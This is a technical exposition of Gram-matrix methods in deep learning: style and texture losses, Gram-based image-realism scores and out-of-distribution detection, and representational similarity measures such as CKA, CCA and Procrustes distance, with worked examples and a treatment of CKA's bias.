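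Li and colleagues tried style transfer with the linear, quadratic and Gaussian kernels and with means and standard deviations, and judged all four kinds of results satisfactory. In late layers, the linear kernel produced thicker strokes and the quadratic kernel finer texture. Since the linear kernel did about as well as the others with less computation, they concluded that style transfer does not need products of filters. However, they compared the images by eye, and the content term in style transfer already determines much of the image. The differences between methods grew when they gave the style term more weight. In texture synthesis, which has no content term, Risser and colleagues found that Gram matrices generally gave better results than means alone.

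### Wasserstein distance and sort matching

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. (A common variant squares the distances.) The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is hard to compute when each sample has hundreds of dimensions, so Huang and Gupta trained a small auxiliary network at each style layer to approximate it.

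Huang and Gupta asked 47 people on a crowdsourcing site to choose between four style transfer methods on five pairs of images. Of the 160 votes, the Wasserstein method got 59, a method by Ulyanov and colleagues 48, the Gram matrix method 31 and a fourth method 22. The Wasserstein method's lead over the Gram matrix method is fairly clear, but its lead over the second-place method could easily be chance, and five pairs are a small sample of styles. Matching late layers also caused an unexpected problem, because objects from the painting appeared in the result. An activation in a late layer depends on much of the image, so matching the full distribution there can nearly restore the painting's layout.

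For a single filter, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by sort matching, which sorts the filter's activations in each image, pairs them by rank and averages the squared differences. In the four-position example, the pairs are 2 with 0 three times and 2 with 4 once, so every squared difference is 4 and the mean is 4. The result is zero only if the two sorted lists are identical. VITAL, a method for visualising filters, uses sort matching.

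Sort matching applied to each filter separately does not detect which filters are active together. For example, let each pair give the activations of two filters at one position. One image has the pairs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at its two positions, and another has $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Each filter has one 0 and one 1 in both images, so the sort-matching loss is zero. The Gram matrices differ because the filters are active together only in the second image. Risser and colleagues therefore kept the Gram loss and added a histogram loss. This loss adjusts each filter's activations to have the same histogram as in the source, then penalises the squared distance between the original and adjusted values. The combination gave steadier brightness and needed about 700 steps on average, compared with 1,000 for the Gram loss alone. The histogram loss alone could break up small structures.

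*A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis* (2020) replaces both losses with a single one. It projects the activation vectors onto random directions, which is the same as taking random weighted sums of the filters, and applies sort matching to each projection. In the two-filter example, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives projections of 0.71 and 0.71 in the first image and 1.41 and 0 in the second, with a mean squared difference of 0.5. If the loss is zero for all directions, the distributions are identical, but in practice the method can sample only some directions. Fujiwara, Mukuta and Harada (2024) used this loss in *Style-NeRF2NeRF* to restyle three-dimensional scenes. Comparing pixels directly had produced blurry scenes, but they did not test the Gram loss.

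Activations with identical distributions can still be arranged differently across positions. In *Neural Style Transfer*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2017) attribute to this the poor results that Gram matrices give on regular patterns with long-range symmetry. They describe a remedy by Berger and Memisevic (2016), who multiply filter activations by activations a fixed number of positions away. For a single filter, the sequences $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$ have the same distribution, but the products of neighbouring activations sum to 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

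### The failure on batch-normalised networks

Huang and Gupta report that Gram matching works much worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a filter's average over many images, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. They believe this makes the activations of the style image and the new image more likely to lie on opposite sides of zero, where the quadratic kernel cannot distinguish them.

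They did not test this explanation, and whether it applies depends on where the activations are taken. After the step that sets negative values to zero, no activations have opposite signs, so the confusion cannot arise. Before that step, a milder version of the problem seems more plausible than full negation. When a filter's mean is near zero, small changes in the mean barely affect the Gram matrix. At constant variance, raising the mean from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.41 to the mean square, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. The optimiser would therefore do little to correct means near zero.

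Huang and Gupta's method worked on both versions of the network, which fits either account, since the Wasserstein distance differs from the Gram loss in many respects besides its sensitivity to sign. A more direct test would be to use the kernel $(x^\top y + c)^2$ on the batch-normalised network and check whether adding the constant restores the quality. Another possible cause is that the usual layer weights suit the activation scales of the original VGG-19 but not those of the normalised one.

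### Comparing collections of images

So far each sample has been a position in an image. Napolitano and Nguyen (2026), in *Gram-MMD*, treat each whole image as one sample to measure how realistic a collection of generated images looks. They compute one Gram matrix per image, list its distinct entries as a vector and standardise each entry. They then use a Gaussian kernel to calculate the MMD between the vectors of the generated images and those of a reference collection of real photographs. Within each image, the quadratic kernel still misses any difference that leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, but between collections the Gaussian kernel compares the full distribution of Gram matrices.

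To choose a network, layer and kernel width, they distorted 50 photographs in 20 ways, each at ten strengths, and looked for scores that rose steadily with the distortion's strength. Among 780 combinations, the encoders of two image-compression networks did best, and VGG-19 appeared only once in the top 20. They compared their score with CMMD, which applies MMD to the outputs of the caption-matching network CLIP.

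On KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 distorted photographs with human quality ratings, all three selected versions of Gram-MMD followed the ratings more closely than CMMD. The comparison favours Gram-MMD somewhat, because the 20 distortions used to select its settings correspond to types in KADID-10k, while CMMD kept its standard setting. In a second test, on 480 AI-generated images that people had rated for realism from 0 to 100, Gram-MMD fell steadily as the ratings rose, while CMMD fell only up to a rating of about 60 and could not rank the more realistic images.

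The third test used KITTI, a set of real street photographs, as the reference collection. Napolitano and Nguyen compared it with computer-generated street scenes modelled on KITTI and with real photographs of cars from another dataset. The computer-generated scenes were slightly closer to KITTI under CMMD (0.494, compared with 0.517 for the car photographs), presumably because they show similar subjects. Under Gram-MMD, the car photographs were closer by a factor of 97.

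That factor needs checking because the two Gram-MMD values, about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$, are unusually small. With the stated kernel width, half of the pairs of KITTI photographs have a similarity of at most 0.61, and chance differences between samples of 1,000 images would normally be several orders of magnitude larger. This suggests that the kernel was in effect much wider, in which case the score compares little more than average Gram matrices. Napolitano and Nguyen also point out that any MMD score can place a narrow collection far from a varied reference, even if every image in the collection is realistic.

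### Detecting unusual inputs

A classifier assigns a category even to a photograph that fits none of its categories, often with high confidence. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used Gram matrices to flag such images. For each category, they recorded the smallest and largest value of each Gram entry among the training images that the network assigned to that category. A new image gets a penalty for each entry outside its predicted category's range, in proportion to how far outside the entry is. The detector divides each layer's total penalty by that layer's average on ordinary images, adds the results, and flags the image if the sum exceeds a threshold.

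They also raised activations to powers of up to 10 before computing the products, then took the corresponding root of each Gram entry. High powers emphasise strong activations and capture some of what ordinary Gram matrices miss. In the four-position example, squaring the activations and then taking the square root of the Gram entry gives 8 for one image and 16 for the other, while the ordinary Gram matrix gives 16 for both.

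With its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the detector flagged 97.6% of photographs of house numbers when applied to a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). It beat or matched earlier methods in 21 of 24 comparisons, although some of those methods had been tuned on examples of the unusual images. It did poorly when the unusual images resembled the training set. When the network was trained on either CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100 and tested on the other, the detector flagged only 10.5% to 32.8% of the unusual images, depending on the network and on which dataset it was trained on.

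Products of different filters contributed little to these results. Excluding comparisons between the two CIFAR datasets, the average detection rate was 95.7% with the whole matrix and 95.4% with only the diagonal entries, which involve one filter each. Early layers were also more informative than late ones. The detector seems to have relied mainly on unusual strengths of simple features, which would explain why it performed poorly on new categories of similar-looking photographs.

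Later tests on other datasets partly confirm this pattern. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random unusual image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. In *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the Gram detector scored 89.2% on images very different from ImageNet but only 68.3% on similar ones. On ImageNet-O, one of the similar datasets, it scored 55.8%, barely better than guessing. It did better in *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images. There it scored 88.1% on similar images and averaged 95.5% overall, ahead of the more recent detectors ViM (93.1%) and ATS (89.5%). *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) adapts the method to photographs of skin lesions, where an unfamiliar condition may look much like a familiar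 one.

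## Centered kernel alignment step by step

To compare two networks, or two layers of one network, CKA turns their example Gram matrices into a score between 0 and 1.

### The procedure

1. Run the same $n$ examples through both layers and store the activations as $X$ ($n \times p_1$) and $Y$ ($n \times p_2$), with the examples in the same order.
2. Choose a kernel and compute the kernel matrices $K$ and $L$. With the linear kernel, these are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$.
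3. Centre both matrices to get $HKH$ and $HLH$.
4. Multiply the centred matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by $(n-1)^2$. The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).
5. Compute the HSIC of each matrix with itself, and divide by the square root of their product.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F}.$$

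The factor $(n-1)^2$ cancels in CKA, and the two norms come from comparing each centred matrix with itself. Cortes and colleagues show that centring only one of the two matrices gives the same inner product as centring both, because centring twice has the same effect as centring once ($HH = H$).

Gretton and colleagues (2005) proposed HSIC to test whether two sets of paired measurements are independent. With the linear kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every filter in one layer and every filter in the other. It is also the squared MMD between the observed pairs and pairs whose members are drawn independently. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, and step 5 removes this effect.

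For centred $X$ and $Y$, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares. It is zero only if every filter in one layer is uncorrelated with every filter in the other. The score cannot exceed 1 because it is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, flattened into vectors. It reaches 1 only if one matrix is a multiple of the other. Statisticians have known the linear version since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

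The three-example matrices from the first section are already centred. There, $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = 5$, $\|X^\top X\|_F = \sqrt{10}$ and $\|Y^\top Y\|_F = 2$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{5}{2\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.79.$$

Now double the second column of $X$, as if the first network's second filter had twice the activations:

$$X' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X'^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X'^\top X' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

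The numerator rises to 8, but $\|X'^\top X'\|_F$ rises to $\sqrt{76}$, and the score falls to $8/(2\sqrt{76}) \approx 0.46$. Doubling both columns would have left it at 0.79. Four identical copies of the second filter would also have lowered it to 0.46, because they add the same amount to $XX^\top$ as one filter with doubled activations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that scaling or duplicating features changes how much each direction contributes to CKA, even when the layer contains no new information.

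### The Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian (RBF) version uses different kernel matrices but the same steps 3 to 5. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately for each layer. This makes the score invariant to overall scaling, which it would not be with a fixed $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ equal to the median distance, the original $X$ and $Y$ score about 0.89.

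The Gaussian kernel can detect relationships that the linear one misses. Suppose a filter in one network has activations $(-1, 0, 1)$ on three examples, and a filter in another network has their absolute values, $(1, 0, 1)$. The first list determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is 0. Gaussian CKA, with $\sigma$ again set to the median distance, is 0.26.

The choice of $\sigma$ matters most at the extremes. When $\sigma$ is very large, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to $1 - d^2/2\sigma^2$, and centring leaves only a multiple of the ordinary inner product, so the score approaches linear CKA. When $\sigma$ is very small, each example is similar only to itself, so both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix and the score approaches 1 for any two layers in which no two examples have the same activations. Between these extremes, a small $\sigma$ emphasises which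 examples are close neighbours, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

### Computing cost and image positions

For linear CKA, the feature route computes $X^\top Y$, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$, which takes about $n(p_1p_2 + p_1^2 + p_2^2)$ multiplications. The example route computes $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which takes about $n^2(p_1 + p_2)$. The feature route takes fewer multiplications when the layers have clearly fewer features than examples. Gaussian CKA can use only the example route because its feature space is infinite-dimensional.

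For a convolutional layer, the number of features depends on what one does with the positions, and researchers use three methods.

- Flattening gives every filter at every position its own column. A layer with 16 filters on a 32 × 32 grid then has 16,384 features.
- Averaging each filter over all positions leaves 16 features. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, did this.
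- Treating each position as a separate example also leaves 16 features but multiplies the number of rows by 1,024. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, recommend this for comparing the same layer in two networks, where the positions correspond, and flattening for different layers, where they may not.

These methods give different Gram matrices. If $x_{ik}$ is the list of filter activations at position $k$ of image $i$, and there are $m$ positions, the entries before centring are

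$$\text{flattened: } \sum_k x_{ik}^\top x_{jk}, \qquad \text{averaged: } \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{k,l} x_{ik}^\top x_{jl}.$$

Flattening compares each position only with the same position in the other image, while averaging compares it with every position in the other image. With one filter and two positions, images with activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have an inner product of 0 when flattened, but both average to 0.5, so they become identical after averaging. Two photographs of a dog, one with the dog on the left and one with it on the right, can therefore be similar under averaging and dissimilar under flattening.

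The inner products of flattened activations also stay the same if we shuffle the positions in one network in the same way for every image, even though the shuffle destroys the spatial structure. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) object to this invariance in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* and propose a distance that allows one network's activations to be shifted as a whole but not shuffled. The best shift they found between pairs of trained networks was usually close to zero.

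### Canonical correlation analysis

Before CKA, the main tool for such comparisons was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the first layer's filters and a weighted sum of the second layer's filters that correlate as strongly as possible over the examples. It then finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until there are as many pairs as the narrower layer has dimensions. The correlations within these pairs are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, and the score is usually their mean or the mean of their squares.

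To compute them, replace the columns of $X$ with an orthonormal basis $Q_X$ (columns of length 1 at right angles to each other that span the same space), and do the same for $Y$. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. If the first layer is the narrower one, with $p_1$ features, the mean of their squares is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2.$$

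An invertible linear map of a layer's activations leaves the spanned space unchanged, so it cannot affect the score.

This makes CCA useless in the three-example case. Every centred list of three numbers is a weighted sum of the two columns of $X$, so CCA is 1 for any centred single-filter $Y$ that isn't constant. For example, $(5,-2,-3)$ is 5 times the first column minus 2 times the second. The linear CKA between $X$ and this $Y$ is 0.54, and it ranges from 0.32 to 0.95 over all possible single-filter $Y$.

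The proof of Kornblith and colleagues' theorem shows why every score with this invariance has the same problem. Suppose that $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z)$ for every invertible $A$, and that $X$ and $Y$ are $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires $p \ge n$. We can add $p - n$ rows to each matrix to get invertible square matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$ is invertible and $XA = Y$, so $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for any $Z$. With centred activations, $n - 1$ independent features are enough, as in the example with two filters and three images.

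CCA becomes less informative well before that limit. Projecting a random direction in the space of centred lists onto the span of $p_2$ features preserves, on average, a fraction $p_2/(n-1)$ of its squared length. The mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers should therefore be about $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer. With 16,384 flattened features and 50,000 images, this is 0.33.

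### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. They drop the smaller components because they consider many of them noise. In one of their tests, a network classified images almost as accurately after they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to 25 well-chosen directions.

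Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations instead of a plain one. The weight of the $i$th correlation is $\sum_j |h_i^\top x_j|$, where $x_j$ is the $j$th column of $X$ and $h_i$ contains the values of the $i$th weighted sum over the examples. This gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations. Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with their final state and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised first remained stable, while the 100 least stable ones kept drifting, which supports treating the least stable directions as noise.

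Neither variant fully solves the problem of wide layers. If every canonical correlation is 1, any weighted mean of them is also 1, so PWCCA fails in the same case as CCA. SVCCA helps only if it removes enough components. In the three-example case, the two principal components of $X$ explain 75% and 25% of the variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both and the score stays at 1. Keeping only the first component would lower the score to 0.87.

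### Linear CKA as weighted CCA

Linear CKA also weights directions by their variance, but it does so for both layers and without a cut-off. To see this, write each centred Gram matrix in terms of its eigenvectors:

$$XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad YY^\top = \sum_j \mu_j v_j v_j^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ contains the examples' scores on one principal component of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to that component's variance. The same holds for $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ in the second layer. Since the trace of $u_iu_i^\top v_jv_j^\top$ is $(u_i^\top v_j)^2$,

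$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The $u_i$ are an orthonormal basis for the columns of $X$, and the $v_j$ for those of $Y$, so we can use them as $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top v_j)^2.$$

Both measures add up the squared correlations between principal components. CCA counts every pair equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components. In the small example, the values of $\lambda$ are 3 and 1, $\mu$ is 2, and the squared correlations with $Y$ are 0.75 and 0.25. CCA adds the squared correlations to get 1. The numerator of CKA is $3\cdot2\cdot0.75 + 1\cdot2\cdot0.25 = 5$, as before. CKA falls when the second column doubles because the larger component then explains 86% of the variance, but its squared correlation with $Y$ drops to 0.36.

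Kornblith and colleagues also show that regularised CCA links ordinary CCA to linear CKA. It replaces each CCA weight of 1 with $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives ordinary CCA, and as $\kappa$ grows, the suitably normalised score approaches linear CKA.

Because centered kernel alignment weights components by variance, a few large ones can determine the score. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram matrices agreed mainly on the largest components. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, and the dataset has 10 categories.

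### Matching layers across networks

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, each starting from different random weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time. Regression and PWCCA give scores that depend on which layer comes first, so Kornblith and colleagues added the scores from both directions.

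They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 words and word fragments as examples. Each transformer had 12 sublayers of equal width, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. They recorded the activations at four different points inside each sublayer, and the table gives the range over these points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
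|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
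| Gaussian CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.8 × median | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

CKA performs far better than the other measures on the convolutional networks. Linear HSIC differs from CKA only in step 5, the normalisation, so its result shows how much that step matters. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with variance thresholds from 50% to 99%, and none revealed the layer structure.

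The case against CCA is weaker for transformers. At three of the four points, CCA's mean squared correlation identified layers better than linear CKA did, and at the fourth linear CKA was better (95.6% against 87.8%). CCA most likely failed on the convolutional networks because their layers differ in width. Their flattened layers range from 16,384 features at the start to 64 at the end. The score that CCA gives to unrelated layers rises with the width of the wider one, so a narrow layer can look most similar to the widest layer available. That would also explain why the mean correlation did worse than guessing. Averaging over positions first, as Morcos and colleagues did, would have left 16 to 64 features per layer and might have made CCA work, but Kornblith and colleagues do not report that variant.

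The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is reasonable for identical architectures. However, a measure can pass by ranking layers correctly even if its values mean little. CKA's values also depend on the number of examples, because the usual estimate of HSIC is biased.

### Representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries above the diagonal of one network's dissimilarity matrix with the corresponding entries of the other's, typically by rank. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that in RSA the analyst chooses both the dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation, while CKA fixes both once the kernel is chosen.

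With squared Euclidean distances, RSA is very close to linear CKA. The squared distance between examples $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. Centring the table of squared distances removes the first two terms and leaves $-2HKH$. The cosine similarity between two such centred tables is therefore exactly linear CKA. Ordinary RSA skips this centring and usually compares ranks, so changes that preserve the order of the distances don't affect its score.

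Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what difference remains. If the layers have different widths, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. For centred activations,

$$\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Dividing $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ by $\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F$ gives a cosine between 0 and 1 that does not depend on overall scale. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values. Procrustes distance takes longer to compute than linear CKA for wide layers, because finding the best rotation takes on the order of $p^3$ steps on top of the matrix products.

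The table applies five measures to the small example. All of them also ignore a constant shift of the activations.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | $X$ and $Y$ | Second column of $X$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map of either layer | 1 | 1 |
| Regression of $X$ on $Y$ ($R^2$) | any invertible linear map of $Y$; rotation and overall scaling of $X$ | 0.63 | 0.40 |
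| Linear CKA | rotation and overall scaling | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Procrustes cosine | rotation and overall scaling | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | rotation, overall scaling and anything else that keeps the order of distances | 0.50 | 0 |

CKA and Procrustes agree on the original matrices by coincidence. They have the same invariances but can differ sharply, because CKA squares the singular values, which makes small directions count for less. Suppose one layer has a direction with variance 10 and ten more with variance 1 each, and a second layer has only the large direction. The second layer lacks half of the first layer's variance, yet linear CKA is $10/\sqrt{110} \approx 0.95$, while the Procrustes cosine is $10/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.71$.

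*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether several measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do, such as deleting important directions. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. The paper suggests that CKA's weak response to moderate differences between singular values may partly explain why it did worse than Procrustes distance.

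Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two layers that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The usual dissimilarity, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$, can violate this inequality. Suppose layer A has one filter, layer C has one filter that is uncorrelated with A's, and layer B has both, all with the same variance. CKA is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, so each of those dissimilarities is 0.29, but the dissimilarity between A and C is 1, which is more than their sum. Williams and colleagues warn that such violations can mislead clustering and nearest-neighbour methods. The angle whose cosine is CKA does satisfy the inequality, because it is an angle between vectors.

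### Which invariances are appropriate

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* describes the debate over these measures as one about invariance, because there is no external standard for a good similarity score. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to all linear maps because the next layer can undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to such maps. In a linear model, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) learns first along the input directions with the largest variance. Rotating the inputs does not affect this, but stretching some directions and shrinking others does. Two layers that differ by an arbitrary linear map may therefore contain the same information, but one may be easier to learn from than the other.

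This reply is convincing if the question is what a later layer, or a new classifier, would learn from the activations with limited training. It is weaker if the next layer is already trained and has adapted its weights to the scale of each direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the similar point that a measure's invariances implicitly determine which family of predictors one is using to compare the layers. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves a more specific result for Procrustes distance, which is that on suitably normalised activations, the distance limits how much the information decoded from two networks can differ on average.

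For some questions, the choice of similarity measure makes little difference. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on each of three tasks. They reached similar conclusions with SVCCA and CKA about whether the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function.

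Even invariance to rotation can be too much, because it hides whether two networks have the same individual filters. A layer might have one filter that is active only for fire engines, while a rotated version of the layer spreads the same signal over a hundred filters. CKA, RSA with Euclidean distances and Procrustes distance all treat the two layers as identical. Williams and colleagues describe a stricter distance that allows only reordering of the filters. It pairs the filters of two equally wide layers one to one and takes about as long to compute as Procrustes distance. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends the idea to layers of different widths by letting a filter in one layer partly match several filters in the other.

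## Bias and sampling error in alignment scores

Two layers with nothing in common can have a CKA above 0.9 when there are few examples and many features. Researchers compute the score from a sample of the possible images, and in brain studies from a sample of neurons as well, so it differs from the value that unlimited data would give. Some of the difference is random, and the rest is bias, which would remain after averaging over many repetitions of the experiment.

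### Why unrelated layers score high

If two $n \times p$ matrices $X$ and $Y$ have independent standard normal entries, their linear CKA approaches 0 as the number of examples $n$ grows. We can approximate the score for finite $n$ by calculating the expected values of its numerator and denominator separately.

Centring leaves each feature with $n-1$ independent values. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is then in effect a sum of $n-1$ products of unrelated numbers, and its expected square is $n-1$. There are $p^2$ entries, so

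$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = (n-1)\,p^2.$$

The $p(p-1)$ off-diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ also have an expected square of $n-1$. Each of the $p$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n-1$ squares, with mean $n-1$ and variance $2(n-1)$, so its expected square is $(n-1)^2 + 2(n-1) = (n-1)(n+1)$. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top X\|_F^2 = (n-1)\,p\,\big[(p-1) + (n+1)\big] = (n-1)\,p\,(n+p).$$

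The same holds for $Y$, and the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For 100 examples and 1,000 features this is about 0.91, and for 1,000 examples and 100 features it is about 0.09. The formula is approximate because it uses a ratio of expected values in place of the expected value of the ratio. For layers of different widths, the same steps give $\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{n+p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{n+p_2}}$.

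The example Gram matrices show why the score is high. Leaving centring aside, each diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ is the squared length of one example's activation vector, which averages $p$. The off-diagonal entries average 0 and typically have a size of around $\sqrt p$. In a wide layer, $XX^\top$ is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and so is $YY^\top$. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and sum the products, the diagonal contributes about $np^2$ and the off-diagonal entries contribute zero on average, so the expected numerator comes entirely from comparing each example with itself.

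The features of real layers are correlated, which lowers the chance level. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$th principal component, the effective dimension $D = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ replaces $p$ in the formula, at least for normally distributed activations. $D$ equals $p$ when all directions have equal variance and is close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it.

The bias also hides real similarity. Suppose each feature of $Y$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with the matching feature of $X$ and is unrelated to the others. The true CKA is $\rho^2$, but the same calculation gives

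$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p + n\rho^2}{n+p}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, 100 examples and 1,000 features, the true value is 0.25, but the score is about 0.93, close to the 0.91 for unrelated layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for a fixed number of examples, the score of such a pair approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the value of $\rho$.

### The unbiased HSIC estimator

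Song and colleagues (2012) derived an estimate of HSIC without this bias. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

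The first term compares the two tables entry by entry, leaving out the diagonal. The other two terms replace ordinary centring, which would bring back self-comparisons through the row and column means. The result equals an average over all sets of four different examples, so $n$ must be at least 4. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and denominator of CKA.

A case with four images shows the effect. Two networks each have one filter whose activation is 1 for two of the images and −1 for the other two. If we keep the first network's activations fixed and shuffle the second's, there are six possible arrangements. Two of them split the images in the same way as the first network, and standard CKA is 1. The other four have zero correlation with the first network's activations, and standard CKA is 0. The average is 1/3, although the shuffling has removed any relationship. Debiased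 CKA is 1 for the two matching arrangements and −0.5 for the other four, so its average is 0. A negative score means that the layers agree less than expected by chance.

The average is exactly 0 here because the denominator is the same for every arrangement. Usually the denominator also varies from sample to sample, and dividing one unbiased estimate by the square root of a product of two others does not give an unbiased result, so debiased CKA is only approximately unbiased. It is also still sensitive to outliers.

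### Random matrices and shuffled brain data

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested standard and debiased CKA on random numbers and on brain recordings. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero, while standard CKA rose with the number of columns. They say that independent random data can give standard CKA its maximum score. Here, however, the approximation for unequal widths rises only from 0.07 to 0.71, because one matrix always has 1,024 columns. A score near 1 requires both layers to be much wider than the number of examples.

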